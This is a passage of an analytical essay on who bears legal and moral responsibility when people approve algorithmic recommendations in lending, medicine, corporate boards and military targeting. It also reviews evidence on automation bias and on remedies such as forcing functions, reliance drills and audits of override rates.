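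The hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence, and could itself be negligent if it bought an unsuitable system or gave doctors no time to check it. PYMNTS reports that a new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. The system's maker may not have to meet medical device rules, because US federal law exempts some advisory software if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption depends on what the software enables doctors to do, so it can apply even if a busy doctor never reviews that basis.

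### A board that relies on a model

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects good-faith reliance on other people, such as accountants, lawyers and bankers, if the directors reasonably believe them to be experts and the company chose them with reasonable care. Software isn't a person, so a director who asks a chatbot whether to buy a competitor probably can't claim this protection for relying on its answer. Her claim is stronger if the finance director uses a model, checks the result and presents it as his own advice.

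An executive's presentation to the board has to contain something worth relying on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who knew little about the terms. A finance director who reads out a model's forecast without knowing its assumptions would put the board in a similar position.

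Australian law is more explicit. It presumes that a director's reliance on advice from employees or experts is reasonable only if she acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. When deciding whether to close a branch, she might ask how accurate the model's earlier forecasts were and whether its calculations included customers who would leave.

Directors face less risk in practice than these standards suggest. Courts seldom second-guess a business decision that an informed board made in good faith, and Delaware companies can protect their directors from damages for carelessness. If a board relies on a bad forecast and the company loses money, the shareholders will usually bear the loss. If the board approves a hiring tool that discriminates, the company may be liable to the applicants even though no director is.

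### One rejected loan

Suppose Ana applies for a loan of 20,000 euros in Frankfurt or 20,000 dollars in Denver. A credit agency gives her a low score, the bank's software recommends refusal, and a loan officer signs the refusal letter after 30 seconds. The table covers the case where the bank refuses nearly everyone with such a score, and where Colorado's new law and the EU's new consumer-credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, are both in force.

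| Who | What they owe Ana in Frankfurt | What they owe Ana in Denver |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Notice that it refused her and used automated processing, then an explanation and a human review if she asks | The specific main reasons or notice of her right to them, the agency's name and the score, the software's role, and a human review where commercially reasonable |
| The credit agency | A lawful basis for an automated decision, an explanation of how it used her data, and correction of errors | A free copy of her report if she asks within 60 days, and an investigation of anything she disputes |
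| The supplier of the bank's software | Usually nothing directly, though it will owe the bank a system that people can oversee once the AI Act's duties apply | Usually nothing directly, though it owes the bank documentation and shares the fault if the system leads to discrimination |
| The loan officer | Usually nothing personally | Usually nothing personally |

American law requires the bank to tell Ana that the agency did not make the decision, but in Frankfurt the agency's score may itself count as the decision, even though the bank signed the letter.

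If the agency has recorded someone else's unpaid phone bill under Ana's name, she has a good chance of finding out in either city. In Denver, the bank has to give specific reasons, such as an unpaid debt, rather than just say that her score was too low, and she can dispute the entry with the agency. In Frankfurt, she can ask to see her data and have the mistake corrected. The loan officer probably wouldn't have noticed the mistake even after an hour with the file, because the bill looks genuine.

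Ana would find it harder to challenge how the score works. Suppose it penalises people on short contracts, and she has worked on short contracts for ten years without missing a payment. The American notice might list "length of employment" without showing how much it mattered. In a 2025 case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision actually used their data. The court suggested that this could be done by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. Ana could then learn whether a permanent contract would have got her the loan. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

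None of these rights entitles her to the money, because a reviewer can read her whole file and lawfully refuse her again. If the bank in Denver never offers the review that Colorado's law requires, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue the bank under that law. In Frankfurt, she can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court herself, and may get compensation if she proves that a breach of the GDPR caused her harm.

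## Can responsibility disappear when a person only approves a recommendation?

Responsibility usually doesn't disappear when a person only approves a recommendation. Some philosophers argue that learning machines create a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Part of their argument also applies to people who approve recommendations they can't check. But in most such cases somebody chose to organise the work that way, and that person may be to blame. The opposite danger is that the approver takes the blame for other people's decisions. These are questions of moral blame, whereas the law can make a bank or a state pay even when no individual was at fault.

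### The argument about learning machines

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the ordinary rule for assigning responsibility for machines doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Under that rule, the manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and the operator then controls it and answers for it. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines an office lift that has adapted to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that nobody is to blame, because blame requires control and control requires knowing the relevant facts.

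In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers aren't to blame if they warned the buyers about its limits, or if it has learned to make choices they couldn't predict. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish her. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be responsible themselves. He thinks a force owes it even to its enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

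Both philosophers consider having a person check the machine. Matthias dismisses the idea in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He argues that the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need it if an expert were always there to check it. He also thinks people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them.

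Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects the speed of combat to push people out of the decision. But he notices that a version of the problem remains even with approval. A fighter pilot may have to rely on icons a computer has labelled friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a label is wrong and the pilot fires, and he leaves the question open.

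### The same argument for an approver

Decision-support software doesn't have to learn on the job or act by itself, so a gap argument about approvers has to rest mainly on what they can know. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a building that a system lists as a command post. A clinic moved in last spring, but nobody updated the database, and her headquarters allows three minutes per target. The argument would go like this:

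1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or could have known, the facts that made it wrong.
2. The commander controlled the decision but couldn't know the grounds for the recommendation.
3. The software's designers and the database staff knew more about the grounds, or could have, but didn't control the decision.
4. So nobody is fully to blame for the attack on the clinic.

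The commander couldn't have found out about the clinic in three minutes, but she may still be to blame, because she knew she had only three minutes. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still to blame for a crash, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies this idea to pilots. A pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the systems later prevent him from avoiding a collision, he may be to blame for it. The commander could likewise have asked before the campaign how old the records were, and refused to approve strikes if nobody could tell her.

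How much blame a person deserves for approving a bad recommendation depends on what else she could have done. A general can demand a slower pace, but a claims clerk who refuses to sign may lose her job to someone who will. The clerk is less to blame, though she may still be at fault if she never tells anyone about the problem. If her employer has assured her that another team verifies every record, she may have had no reason to object.

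The designers and the headquarters didn't control this particular strike, but they made decisions that affected every strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check a system. Whoever set the three-minute limit also made checking difficult. That person needed only statistical knowledge to set such a policy. Matthias might object that this isn't enough, since even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, this doesn't guarantee anything about a particular lift. But a headquarters that knows how many of its records are out of date knows roughly how many wrong buildings it will hit, even if it doesn't know which ones.

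Part of Sparrow's own argument supports this reply. He says if a manufacturer discloses a weapon's limits, those who send it into battle anyway take over the responsibility. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument fails even for fully autonomous weapons.

### Do partial faults leave something over?

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If a doctor carelessly prescribes ten times the right dose and a pharmacist notices but hands it over anyway, both can be fully to blame, and neither can reduce his blame by pointing to the other. So if the commander, the database staff and the headquarters each made a modest mistake, they don't divide a fixed amount of blame between them. Their mistakes may still seem too small for the deaths of everyone in the clinic, but a small fault can also do great harm when only one person is involved. If a driver glances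 at her phone and kills a cyclist, we may feel that her fault is too small for the harm, but we don't conclude that some of the responsibility is missing.

It can still be very hard to find out who did what. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands, and *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it gets harder to say who is responsible as systems become more complex. But this is a lack of evidence, which better records could reduce, and it doesn't mean that nobody was at fault.

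An organisation may also be to blame as a whole, as the philosopher Philip Pettit has argued. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. The company's managers had turned down captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. The official inquiry found faults in individuals and sloppiness throughout the company. The captain was in much the same position as an approver whose screen doesn't show what she needs to know.

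By Sparrow's test, a company would be as hard to punish as his aircraft, because neither can suffer. But a company can explain what it did, compensate the families and change its procedures, and its people can lose money or their jobs if it doesn't. It is still safest to blame individuals as well as the organisation, because the company might pay a fine while the managers who refused the warning light carry on as before.

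### When nobody was careless

Now suppose the clinic had moved in only the night before the attack. The database staff had checked the record that week, a recent image showed soldiers outside, and the commander spent an hour on the file. Nobody is to blame, but the same thing could have happened with paper files. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

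Sparrow also accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, so his objection would apply to decision support only if it typically did the same.

Responsibility could disappear if the systems became very good. Suppose a system makes far fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, the supplier has disclosed the system's error rate, and approvers reasonably stop checking most of its output. Some people will still die because of its mistakes, and perhaps nobody will have done anything wrong. But the force knew that some of these deaths would occur and decided to accept them. Whoever made that decision can still owe the families an explanation and compensation, even if it was the right decision.

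Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Punishing a volunteer for a death she couldn't have prevented looks unfair even if she agreed to be punished, because she isn't guilty of it. The proposal may be more useful before an attack than after one, because a general who will have to answer for every wrong strike has a strong reason to ask how old the records behind a recommendation are.

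### Tracking and tracing

In the debate on autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" is the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use force and remain responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control.

One condition, called tracking, requires a decision-making system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system includes the people in it as well as the software. To test this, we ask what would happen if the facts were different, for example whether the system would register children if they were at the target, and whether the attack would stop.

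A system can give correct answers for a long time and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photos without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The other condition, tracing, sets two requirements that at least one person who designs or uses the system must meet. She must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. The two authors describe a case where nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The two authors consider this a genuine responsibility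 gap. But whoever sent the commanders to war without training may be at fault, so the case shows a lack of control more clearly than a lack of anyone to blame.

The table applies both conditions to a target list and a loan.

| | Target list | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | If a clinic moved into a listed building, would someone find out and stop the attack? | If an applicant with a low score could clearly afford the loan, would the bank lend to her? |
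| How it could fail | The list repeats an old label, whatever the building is now | The score penalises short contracts, even for people who have always paid on time |
| Tracing | Does anyone who knows how old the records are also expect to answer for the strikes? | Does anyone who knows what the score ignores also expect to answer for the refusals? |
| How it could fail | The database staff know the records are old, but only the commander expects to answer for the strikes | The credit-risk team knows the score's weaknesses but thinks the loan officers decide |

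Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A bank could meet both without any loan officers if its score responded well to people's ability to repay and a manager understood the score and answered for the refusals. A bank that failed both conditions would still fail them if it hired someone to sign each refusal after 30 seconds.

Even a system that meets both conditions can be used for terrible things. A commander who knowingly attacks civilians with a weapon that can't recognise them is in control of it, which is why she is guilty. The account also leaves open how reliably a system must respond and whose reasons count when, for example, a bank may care mainly about profit and a regulator also cares about fairness. Being "in the position to understand" is easy to satisfy, since a manager who never opened the test report was in a position to read it. This may be enough to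 blame her afterwards, but it wouldn't have prevented the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want the person to be motivated to prevent harm, which is much harder to verify.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame for its failures, even if she had little control over them.

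One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency pumps, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. The plant's managers had also failed to test valves properly and had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

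In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but according to the police she had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, whereas prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, and so were the Three Mile Island operators to some degree, but Elish argues that they received more of the blame than their control over the system justified.

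The operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. The machine had indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident. They also seem to be at greater risk if they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

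An approver always appears to have had that chance, because she could have said no. In the clinic example, her name is on the order, but the decision to allow three minutes per target may be recorded in a staffing plan that no investigator thinks to request. But Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. After the strike on the school in Minab, nobody publicly named the officer who approved it. An organisation under pressure may find it safer to name nobody than to blame one person, who could then talk about her orders.

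### How observers divide blame

Experiments provide some support for Elish. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described fatal crashes in which two drivers, each a person or a machine, shared control of a car. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less, so the human driver received more blame than the machine.

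Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked people about bail decisions in which a person or an AI program served as adviser or decision-maker. Participants blamed people and programs about equally for the same task. But they expected people, more than programs, to take on obligations for the future. This makes sense because only a person can promise to be more careful.

The most detailed evidence on people who approve recommendations comes from mock-jury studies. In one, by Tobia and colleagues, doctors had some protection when they followed an AI's advice to give standard care.

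In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one version and a cancer in the other. Otherwise, the stories differed only in what participants learned about the AI. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

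| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's own mistake was the same in every row. Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the problem than when there was no AI. They were hardly more lenient when the AI had also missed it, and that difference could be chance. So an approver seems to take on extra blame for overriding a correct warning but to get little relief for agreeing with a wrong output. Telling participants how often the AI is wrong made them considerably more lenient in the brain-bleed case. The effect was smaller in the cancer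 case and could also be chance.

Hindsight probably explains part of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a doctor for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves. An AI's mark on the scan points it out before the trial begins. Jurors don't see the hundreds of false marks that the radiologist correctly dismissed that year.

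In some countries, court-appointed experts rather than lay jurors decide whether a doctor is liable, and these experts might take more account of those false marks. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on this question.

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

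Bernstein and colleagues asked only whether the radiologist had failed, so their participants had no chance to blame the hospital or the software company. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, looked at the organisation instead. In eight studies, mostly of companies whose hiring discriminated against women, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. But a company chooses its algorithm and can test it before using it, which is harder to do with a recruiter's private opinions.

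## What keeps a human decision from becoming a formality?

A human decision is more than a formality if the approver can recognise a wrong recommendation and is free to reject it. Lawmakers often assume that approvers can do this. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies on human oversight and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. For example, a welfare agency can answer complaints about a biased score by pointing to the caseworker who signs each decision, and leave the score as it is.

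Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it. This would delay good systems as well as bad ones, but an agency with no evidence that its oversight works has little reason to object to the delay.

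Hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many of the faulty risk scores, but Green regards them as an exception. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether she has an effective way to intervene. The hotline workers met all three conditions. Many approvers don't, and a remedy won't help them much unless it supplies what they lack.

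### Answering before the advice appears

An approver who records her own answer before seeing the system's can compare the two. Many approved AI products for medical imaging work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. The radiologist reads the scan first without the software, then again with its results. This takes extra time because she still does a full reading herself.

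Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and requirements to name an alternative before accepting the first explanation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 people online. Participants were shown photos of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced one of the forcing steps: answering before they saw the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to see it. The table shows how well participants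 picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with an explanation and a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% (same questions, no advice) | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing steps clearly reduced automation bias, all by about the same amount, but they did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions. Participants rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and under the formula for joint accuracy these effects can cancel out. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with an explanation alone and about 67% with a forcing step. A hospital might still want a forcing step if following wrong advice could kill a patient and rejecting right advice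 only means another test.

Participants liked and trusted the AI least in the designs that best protected them from its mistakes. On the full task, which also required finding the best replacement, forcing steps measurably helped only people who enjoy thinking hard. Staff who resent the extra step may try to get around it, for example by typing anything as their first answer and then copying the system's.

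Giving a sincere answer before seeing the software's doesn't prevent anchoring. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already made their own estimates, yet on average they moved about halfway towards the software's figure. Moving that far is sensible if the software is as accurate as the pathologist, but not if it is much less accurate.

In a small analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after adjusting for whether the AI was right. Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may therefore protect a confident expert from bad advice, but also make her less likely to correct her mistakes when the advice is good.

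The software also has to hide its answer until the person deciding has recorded their own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed radiologists, before they opened a scan, whether the AI had labeled it normal. Some radiologists read all the "normal" scans in the AI's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest.

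### Explanations, confidence and dates

An explanation can help the approver see where the system's reasoning went wrong, but only if the approver examines it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many people don't, and instead take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations didn't fully undo the harm.

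Other results are more encouraging, including the 2026 meta-analysis, in which people gained more from AI that came with explanations. The kind of explanation probably matters. According to the medical-education review, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, so a good explanation should make checking quicker. For example, a loan officer can check "refused because the March and April payslips are missing" in a few seconds, but can do little with "refused because of an unstable financial profile".

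Showing the system's confidence has also had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model. In the meal experiment, a message that appeared when the AI was unsure did no better than an explanation alone. A confidence score can do harm if it is far too high, as it was in the Air Force's experimental targeting program.

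Nobody seems to have tested in a trial whether approvers make better decisions when they can see the age of the data. Such a trial would cost little, and the Minab school shows why it could matter. The approver needs to know when someone last checked the site itself. If staff copied a ten-year-old record into new software yesterday, "last updated yesterday" would be true but dangerously misleading.

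A warning label is also easy to ignore if hundreds of records carry one. The software could instead block an old record until someone has compared it with a recent image. Commanders would still need a way to lift the block in an emergency, but recording who lifted it would discourage them from doing so just to save time.

### Training and planted errors

Skill at the task may protect people better than a course on AI. The doctors in Pakistan did badly with wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI training. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. The study was tiny, though, and very experienced readers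 did fall for wrong advice in the mammogram experiment. It also isn't clear that training explains the West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice.

Training can also include practice with wrong advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this at work through reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly puts mistakes into a system's advice and sees whether the user rejects them. Companies already do something similar when they send employees fake scam emails. The mistakes must be ones the user would have avoided without the system, since otherwise the drill measures her skill rather than her reliance.

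The investigator also has to stop a planted mistake before it harms anyone, which is easier when reviewing a loan than when treating a patient in an emergency ward. Hunter and colleagues think some settings, such as nuclear command, are too dangerous for drills outside a training environment. They warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to a private chatbot that nobody monitors. They suggest starting with a simple warning for people who fail a drill, and treating widespread failure as a problem with the workplace.

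Their paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that drills work. The closest evidence comes from visual search, where people miss more targets as targets become rarer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the other Ts, with hardly any false alarms.

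In another experiment with two target letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted displays. A bank that plants only forged payslips might therefore make its staff better at spotting forged payslips but not outdated addresses. Airports face a related problem with the fake weapons they project into X-ray images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

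Drills also take a long time to reveal much about one person. Suppose a bank plants one error in every 100 files and a clerk handles 50 files a day. After 40 working days, she has seen 20 planted errors. If she caught 14 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. The bank would learn more, and sooner, by pooling the whole department's results.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people often use AI systems for convenience, so any remedy that makes them work without AI goes against what they want and gives up some of the benefit.

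### Second reviewers and minimum times

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but this takes roughly twice the staff time. The evidence that it works is mixed even for simple visual searches, according to Becker and colleagues. A second review should work best if the second reviewer can't see the first one's decision and has other evidence to consult. Otherwise, each may assume the other has checked.

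Many organisations require a second signature only for overrides, as Allegheny County did for families with the highest scores. This makes agreeing with the system the easiest option. An organisation could instead send a random sample of decisions to a second reviewer, whether or not the approver followed the advice.

A minimum review time helps only if the approver has something useful to do with it. In the carbohydrate experiment, the 30-second wait came before participants saw the advice, when they could still form their own view. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before responding did not solve the problem of missed rare targets. If a timer only disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds, a tired clerk can spend that time on email and then approve without reviewing anything.

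Capping the number of cases each person reviews deals more directly with overwork. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If a proper review takes ten minutes, the cap for an eight-hour day would be 48 cases. But a cap creates a queue. Delaying a strike for review may spare civilians, while delaying a benefit claim may leave a family without money for food. A cap on benefit claims therefore requires extra staff or provisional payments to claimants.

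### Protecting people who say no

Approvers usually have to explain themselves when they override a recommendation but not when they accept it. Logs of overrides can worsen this imbalance if managers use them to find slow or disobedient staff. The logs are more useful if the organisation also asks for reasons for some approvals and later checks which decisions were right.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which covers platforms such as delivery and taxi apps, goes further than most laws here. According to National Law Review, the staff who monitor a platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) adds that these staff have special protection from adverse treatment. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so little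 is known yet about how well the protection works.

Protecting people who override a system shouldn't exempt their overrides from criticism, since some are mistaken or prejudiced. A bank can promise not to punish a loan officer for overriding in good faith and still tell her that most of her overrides turned out badly. It should also tell her colleague that most of the bad loans he approved had warning signs in the file.

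### What the approver can't fix

An approver can't choose her caseload, repair a database or change a threshold, so much depends on the people who can.

Organizations can test the system before use together with the staff who will approve its output. A vendor's accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors those staff will catch. A hospital could give its own doctors 200 past cases with known outcomes, including some where the software was wrong, and allow them only as much time as they would have on an ordinary shift. If they catch almost none of the errors, the hospital learns this before any patient is at risk.

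Each important source of data and each threshold also needs a named owner. If the Minab school's database entry had had one, the analyst's 2019 note could have gone to that person, who would have had to act on it. The owner needs enough staff to do this, because otherwise naming one only determines who will be blamed for a mistake.

Audits should compare decisions with what happened afterwards, and they should include people the system never flagged. A hospital that reviews only its alerts will miss patients who scored just below the alert threshold and then got worse. Some outcomes remain unknown, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. A bank can learn more about these by lending to a small random sample of people just below its approval threshold and accepting some losses.

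Finally, somebody must have the power to suspend the system without asking the manager whose targets depend on it. That power is of little use unless the work can be done without the system. If a bank has dismissed the people who could assess loans by hand, suspending the software also stops the lending, so managers will be tempted to leave it running.

### A second system as a check

Software can check other software much faster than people can, and Central Command has added checks of this kind to Maven since the Minab strike. But suppose a targeting system is wrong about 100 buildings, 60 because its database is out of date and 40 because it misread an image. A checker that reads images perfectly but uses the same database can catch at most the 40 image errors. The other 60 identifications would seem more reliable because two systems had produced the same result.

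*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* argues that when people and AI both read photographs of the retina, arbitration between them can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. It suggests choosing an AI partly for how well it complements its readers, for example pairing readers who seldom report disease with an AI that reports even doubtful signs. An organisation buying a second system should likewise care less about its overall accuracy than about whether it makes different mistakes from the first, which usually requires different data.

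### Should some approvers go?

If an approver adds nothing, an organisation could remove the approval step, say openly that software makes the decision and accept liability for the software's errors. This is a serious proposal, because a useless approval costs money, misleads the person affected and sets up an employee to take the blame.

There is also evidence that people don't always add much to what software can do alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases leave out the examination and the conversation with the patient, so the trial doesn't support removing doctors from clinics, though it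 is a better argument for removing a clerk who has only the information given to the software.

The time saved by not approving every decision could be used for real reviews. An office that spends two minutes approving each of 100,000 decisions uses about 3,300 hours. In the same time, it could spend 40 minutes on each of the 5,000 most doubtful cases.

Liability would encourage the organisation to improve its software only if it had to pay for most of the mistakes. Many people never complain, and the patients suing UnitedHealth allege that very few of its denials led to an appeal. A company that compensates only people who appeal could find it cheaper to leave the software as it is. The law could require the company to have outsiders check a random sample of its decisions, and to compensate people who never complained if the sample reveals a pattern of errors.

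Open automation suits decisions that the organisation can reverse, such as a refund or a small loan. It doesn't suit an attack, because compensation can't reverse a death and the law of war requires human judgement about whether civilian harm would be excessive. Before removing an approver from any process, the organisation should also check what she contributes in rare cases, because someone who changes only one decision in 1,000 may be preventing a serious mistake that the software would repeat.

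### Signs that somebody is deciding

Green notes that regulators may be suspicious of approvers who agree with a system too often. The suspicion is reasonable, but a low override rate alone doesn't prove that approval has become a formality. The table shows four invented approvers who each decide 1,000 cases.

| Approver | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate |
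|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a mediocre system | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 10% |
| Overrides at random, with the same system | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |
| Careful, with a good system | 8 of 10 | 2 of 990 | 1% |
| Approves everything, with the same good system | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0% |

A regulator who saw only the last column would trust the random approver as much as the careful approver using the same system, and could hardly tell apart the two approvers who use the good system. If the regulator required an override rate of at least 5%, the careful approver with the good system would have to reject about 40 more recommendations, nearly all of them right.

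An organisation learns more by checking whether people override the advice more often when it gets worse. It can plant errors, or look back at days when a fault corrupted the scores, as happened in Allegheny County. If a bank's data feed breaks and its loan officers still accept 99% of recommendations, they probably aren't reading the files.

Approvers who are really deciding also tend to spend longer on difficult cases, open the original evidence and sometimes ask for more before they answer. Their reasons include facts that weren't in the system's summary. Once staff know that managers count these signs, they can fake most of them, for instance by opening every image without looking at it. An auditor could ask an approver to explain a few of last week's decisions with the recommendation hidden, though even a careful approver will have forgotten some details.
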